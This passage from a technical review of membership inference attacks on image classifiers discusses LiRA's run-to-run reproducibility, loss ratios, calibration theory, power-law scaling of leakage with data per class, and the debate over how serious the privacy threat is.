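A developer might want to use LiRA to find the images that most need protection. Jebreel and Sánchez tested whether the images it finds depend on chance. They repeated the experiment 12 times on regularised CIFAR-10 classifiers, with the same 50,000 images and settings but different random seeds. For each run, they listed the images that LiRA correctly identified in at least one model.

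They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of images on every list divided by the number on at least one. They also ranked images by a vulnerability score, the median log-likelihood ratio from models trained on the image minus the median from models not trained on it. The table compares the two ways of choosing images.

| Selection | Images per run | In both of two runs | In all 12 runs | In at least one run | Jaccard, 12 runs |
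|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 0.001% FPR | about 1,550 | 954 | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| Top 2.24% by score | 1,121 | 816 | 368 | 2,280 | 16.1% |
| Flagged at 0.1% FPR | about 6,350 | 4,239 | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |
| Top 10.38% by score | 5,190 | 4,327 | 2,749 | 8,101 | 33.9% |

The similarity of 7.6% is low partly because this measure can only fall as runs are added. At 0.001% FPR, LiRA flagged 367 images in all 12 runs, which is 24% of an average run's list. At 0.1% FPR, the images flagged in every run make up 43% of an average list. Two random lists of 1,550 images would share about 48, and 12 such lists would almost certainly share none. So some images are consistently exposed, while the exposure of many others depends on the run.

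Ranking images by score finds a core of the same size with far fewer unstable images around it. Most disagreements between runs are also close to the cut-off, since about 70% of the images that were in the top 1% in one run but not in another were still in the top 3% in the other run. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore recommend LiRA for ranking images, but not for picking out a small set of vulnerable images from one run.

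Even with a reliable list of vulnerable images, the developer could not solve the problem by deleting them. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) notes that removing vulnerable images often makes others vulnerable, which Carlini and colleagues call the privacy onion effect.

Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that low reproducibility across training runs doesn't protect the people whose images were used to train a released model. An attacker targets one fixed set of weights, so the people those weights expose are at risk even if another training run would have exposed someone else.

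### The loss ratio as a warning sign

A developer can calculate the loss ratio without training any shadow models. Across 41 configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that classifiers with higher ratios were generally more vulnerable to LiRA, and that those with ratios below 2 were much less vulnerable. The ratio reflects differences in confidence that accuracy does not measure, as with the baseline CIFAR-10 classifier.

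The relationship is clearest when the network and dataset stay the same. In one series on CIFAR-10, raising dropout from zero to 50% reduced the loss ratio from 26.1 to 1.75 and the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 5.9% to 1.0%. Test accuracy also fell, from 93.8% to 90.0%.

The ratio is a poor guide to leakage across datasets. The Purchase-100 baseline has a ratio of 1.70 and a TPR of 4.5%, while the regularised CIFAR-10 classifier has a higher ratio, 1.88, but a lower TPR, 2.7%. The CIFAR-100 baseline leaks more than the CIFAR-10 baseline, although its ratio is one-seventh as large.

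Very high ratios are also hard to compare, because the training loss in the denominator is close to zero. In the same CIFAR-10 series, adding rotations raised the training loss from 0.0004 to 0.0010. The ratio fell from 714 to 239, but the TPR fell only from 8.5% to 8.0%. At the other extreme, excessive weight decay gave a ratio of 1.00 because the network had learned almost nothing and was only 19% accurate.

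### Overconfidence and the full probability vector

*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical explanation for the role of confidence. It assumes that the output probabilities for a single image, across models trained on different datasets, follow a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. A class's average probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means less variation between models.

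In their analysis, three quantities determine how well the attack can work:

- The calibration error Δ is the relative amount by which models trained on the image overestimate the probability of its label, on average.
- Data uncertainty is one minus the correct probability of the label. It is high for ambiguous pictures.
- Model uncertainty is one divided by the sum of the parameters. It is high when the outputs depend strongly on which other images were in the training set.

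Zhu and colleagues then bound the attacker's advantage by how far apart the IN and OUT distributions are:

advantage ≤ √( KL(OUT, IN) + KL(IN, OUT) )

The bound rises with the calibration error and falls as either kind of uncertainty increases. This fits the results for regularised classifiers, which are less confident about their training images.

However, "calibration error" (Δ) here means only the relative difference between the average IN and OUT probabilities, because the analysis assumes that models not trained on the image give its label the correct probability on average. A larger difference unsurprisingly helps the attacker. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no one-to-one transformation of a score changes the best achievable trade-off between false positives and false negatives, so improving calibration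 after training doesn't necessarily reduce leakage.

In this analysis, an attacker gains the largest advantage from the full probability vector, less from the true-class probability alone, and the least from a set of labels whose probabilities exceed a cut-off. In the main example, the average true-class probability is 0.5 when the model is trained without the image and 0.6 when it is trained with it, and model uncertainty is 0.25. With ten classes, the bound on the attacker's advantage is about 0.46 for the true-class probability and 0.75 for the full vector. Zhu and colleagues use a weaker form of Pinsker's inequality, and the standard form would halve both bounds.

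The difference between the two bounds grows with the number of classes. It is zero with two classes, since one probability determines the other. With 100 classes, the bound for the full vector exceeds 1 in this example, so it no longer limits the attacker.

How much the full probability vector helps depends on Zhu and colleagues' assumption that the parameters have a fixed sum. Under this assumption, when training on an image raises the parameter of the correct class, those of the wrong classes must fall. This changes how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, which is visible only in the full vector. If the wrong classes kept their parameters, the likelihood ratio would depend only on the true-class probability.

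The experiments don't show which case is closer to real networks. Zhu and colleagues fitted Dirichlet distributions to the outputs of a small network trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, but they compared only the true-class probability with the fit. They also pooled different images of one class, whereas the theory describes one image across many models. They compared the three kinds of output using probabilities simulated from the assumed distribution. Kaya and colleagues provide better evidence. In their test of label smoothing, an attack using all the probabilities greatly outperformed a loss threshold.

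### More examples per class, less leakage

The amount of training data also helps explain why attack success varies. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) found that leakage from fine-tuned classifiers follows a power law in the number of training images per class.

They derive the law from a simple classifier that represents each class by the average of its S training vectors, and scores an image by its inner product with that average. Adding one image moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/S. The average also varies randomly between training sets, by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The gap between the IN and OUT means, measured in standard deviations, is therefore proportional to 1/√S, and for large S

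log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ · log S − ½ · (Φ⁻¹(FPR))² + c

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function and c depends on the image. With four times as many images per class, TPR − FPR at a fixed FPR is halved.

To test this, Tobaben and colleagues trained a new last layer on top of a pretrained vision transformer, using several image datasets of different sizes, and attacked the resulting models with LiRA and 256 shadow models. A regression on the number of images per class and the number of classes explained 93% of the variation in log(TPR − FPR) at 0.1% FPR. At higher false-positive rates, the exponent for images per class was close to the predicted −0.5. Leakage increased with the number of classes, though less clearly.

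Jebreel and Sánchez's transfer-learning results are roughly consistent with the law. Their training sets had about 2,500 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 250 for CIFAR-100, so TPR − FPR should be about 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. The measured ratio was 2.9 with shared variances and 5.4 with separate ones. This is only a rough check, because the datasets also differ in their number of classes.

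The same regression underestimated the leakage from the classifiers that Carlini and colleagues trained from scratch. One reason may be that all the weights of such a network come from the sensitive data. Another is that Carlini and colleagues queried several copies of each image, which made their attack stronger.

Extra data protects the most vulnerable images much less. Tobaben and colleagues measured the TPR of each image separately on Patch Camelyon, a two-class dataset of tissue images. The exponents were between −0.48 and −0.57 for three quantiles of vulnerability, but only −0.27 for the single most vulnerable image. Halving that image's vulnerability would take about 13 times as much data, compared with four times for a typical image.

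They also estimated how much data would reduce leakage to the level that differential privacy guarantees at ε = 1. With two classes and an FPR of 10%, this would take 160 images per class for the average image and seven million for the most exposed one. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data, but it shows that the amount required depends heavily on whether the developer wants to protect the average image or the most exposed one.

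In the power-law model, leakage falls as the training set grows because the effect of adding one image shrinks faster than the random variation does. This does not necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues, who find that more training data makes an attack easier by reducing model uncertainty, because they hold the calibration error fixed.

### The argument that the threat is overstated

Jebreel and colleagues argue in their critical review that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. They object that membership rarely reveals a confidential attribute, and they set four conditions for a convincing attack. They checked 13 published attacks on various datasets, for a total of 61 combinations of attack and dataset.

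| Condition | Met by |
|---|---|
| Generalisation gap of at most 10 points | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Test accuracy within 5% of the best published result | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| PPV of at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 combinations |
| Low or moderate computing cost | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that defences such as differential privacy reduce accuracy too much for the risk they prevent, and that regulators could consider relaxing their requirements.

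The review shows that most published tests used unrealistic targets, so those tests don't show whether the attacks work on better classifiers. The first two conditions describe the classifier the researchers chose to attack, so an attack can fail them even if no one has tested it on a good model.

Jebreel and Sánchez's baseline CIFAR-10 classifier almost meets the first three conditions. Its test accuracy was 93.6%, just below the 94.5% that the review requires, and its gap was 6.3 points. With 10% members, LiRA's PPV was 99.5% at an intended FPR of 0.001%. The regularised and transfer-learned classifiers are better evidence for the review's position because they were more accurate and LiRA found far fewer of their members.

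The review applies a strict condition on computation, classing any attack that trains two or more extra models as computationally demanding. It considers LiRA too demanding for most realistic scenarios. Yet Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 in about 29 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Most attackers would be unable to train 256 copies of a network that takes weeks to train.

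The PPV condition suits cases where someone must prove membership. To reach a PPV of 95% when 10% of candidates are members, a flag must multiply the odds of membership by at least 171. Weaker evidence can still do harm, for example by helping a blackmailer or an insurer decide whom to investigate. Jebreel and colleagues accept that such results may provide leads, but argue that people could plausibly deny being members.

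### The case for a strong attacker and the most exposed images

The opposing view is that an audit should estimate how bad the leakage could be, not how well a typical outsider would do. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) supports this by showing theoretically that, in some simple settings where the goal is to estimate a population's mean, every successful attack needs many more samples from the population than the training set contains.

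That result partly supports the sceptics' view, since an attacker with little data would fail in those settings. But it also means that privacy depends on what the attacker knows, which a developer can't easily measure. Existing attacks may not use all the available knowledge, so a low measured TPR doesn't prove that a model is safe. Assuming a well-informed attacker is the cautious choice, and it is easy for an auditor to do because the developer already has the training set and can use the best threshold.

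*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) argued that attacks designed for high average accuracy fail to capture the risk to the worst-case records. Aerni and colleagues extend this objection to TPR at a low FPR, which is also averaged over records. In their tests, the overall rate was low even though LiRA could almost always identify one image.

That test used ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show how exposed the most vulnerable image is after strong regularisation. Jebreel and Sánchez provide some evidence from 12 repeated runs. Each image was in the training sets of 128 models and missing from another 128. At the strictest threshold, 401 images were each correctly flagged for at least half of the models trained on them, with no false positives, in at least one run. That is an average of at least 33 images per run, although the overall TPR was well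 below 1%.

None of those images met this standard in all 12 runs, so their exposure depended partly on chance. Zero false positives among 128 models is also compatible with a true FPR of up to about 2% for a given image. Still, a low overall TPR doesn't mean every image used to train a regularised classifier is safe.

Jälkö and colleagues share the concern about averages, but they also found that the usual experiments exaggerate leakage. Because the target and the shadow models normally train on random halves of one dataset, their training sets overlap, and the scores vary less than they would if each set came fresh from the population. If N is the size of a training set and N₊ the size of the whole dataset, the variance shrinks by approximately the factor

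1 − N/N₊

With halves, this is 0.5, so the IN and OUT means appear √2 times as far apart in standard deviations. For an image whose true separation is one standard deviation, the TPR at 0.1% FPR would appear to be 4.7% instead of 1.8%. The correction is too large if much of the variation comes from training randomness, which the overlap doesn't affect. An attacker who has the pool the developer drew the training set from would also benefit from the smaller variance.

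The same paper shows that a single LiRA threshold gives different non-members different false-positive rates. Suppose the attack flags an image when the likelihood ratio exceeds 50, and the IN and OUT scores have equal variances. If the means are three standard deviations apart, the image has a TPR of 58% and an FPR of 0.25%. If they are one standard deviation apart, the FPR is only about 0.0005%. When the overall FPR is 0.1%, some people therefore face a risk of false accusation higher than that, and comparing two defences at the same overall FPR can be misleading.

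Offline LiRA largely avoids this problem because its score is the probability that a model not trained on the image would score lower than the target. A threshold of 0.999 gives each image an FPR of about 0.1% if its OUT scores are Gaussian and the attacker has estimated their distribution well. Jälkö and colleagues use this property to adjust online LiRA's scores, so that the TPRs they average are all measured at the same FPR.
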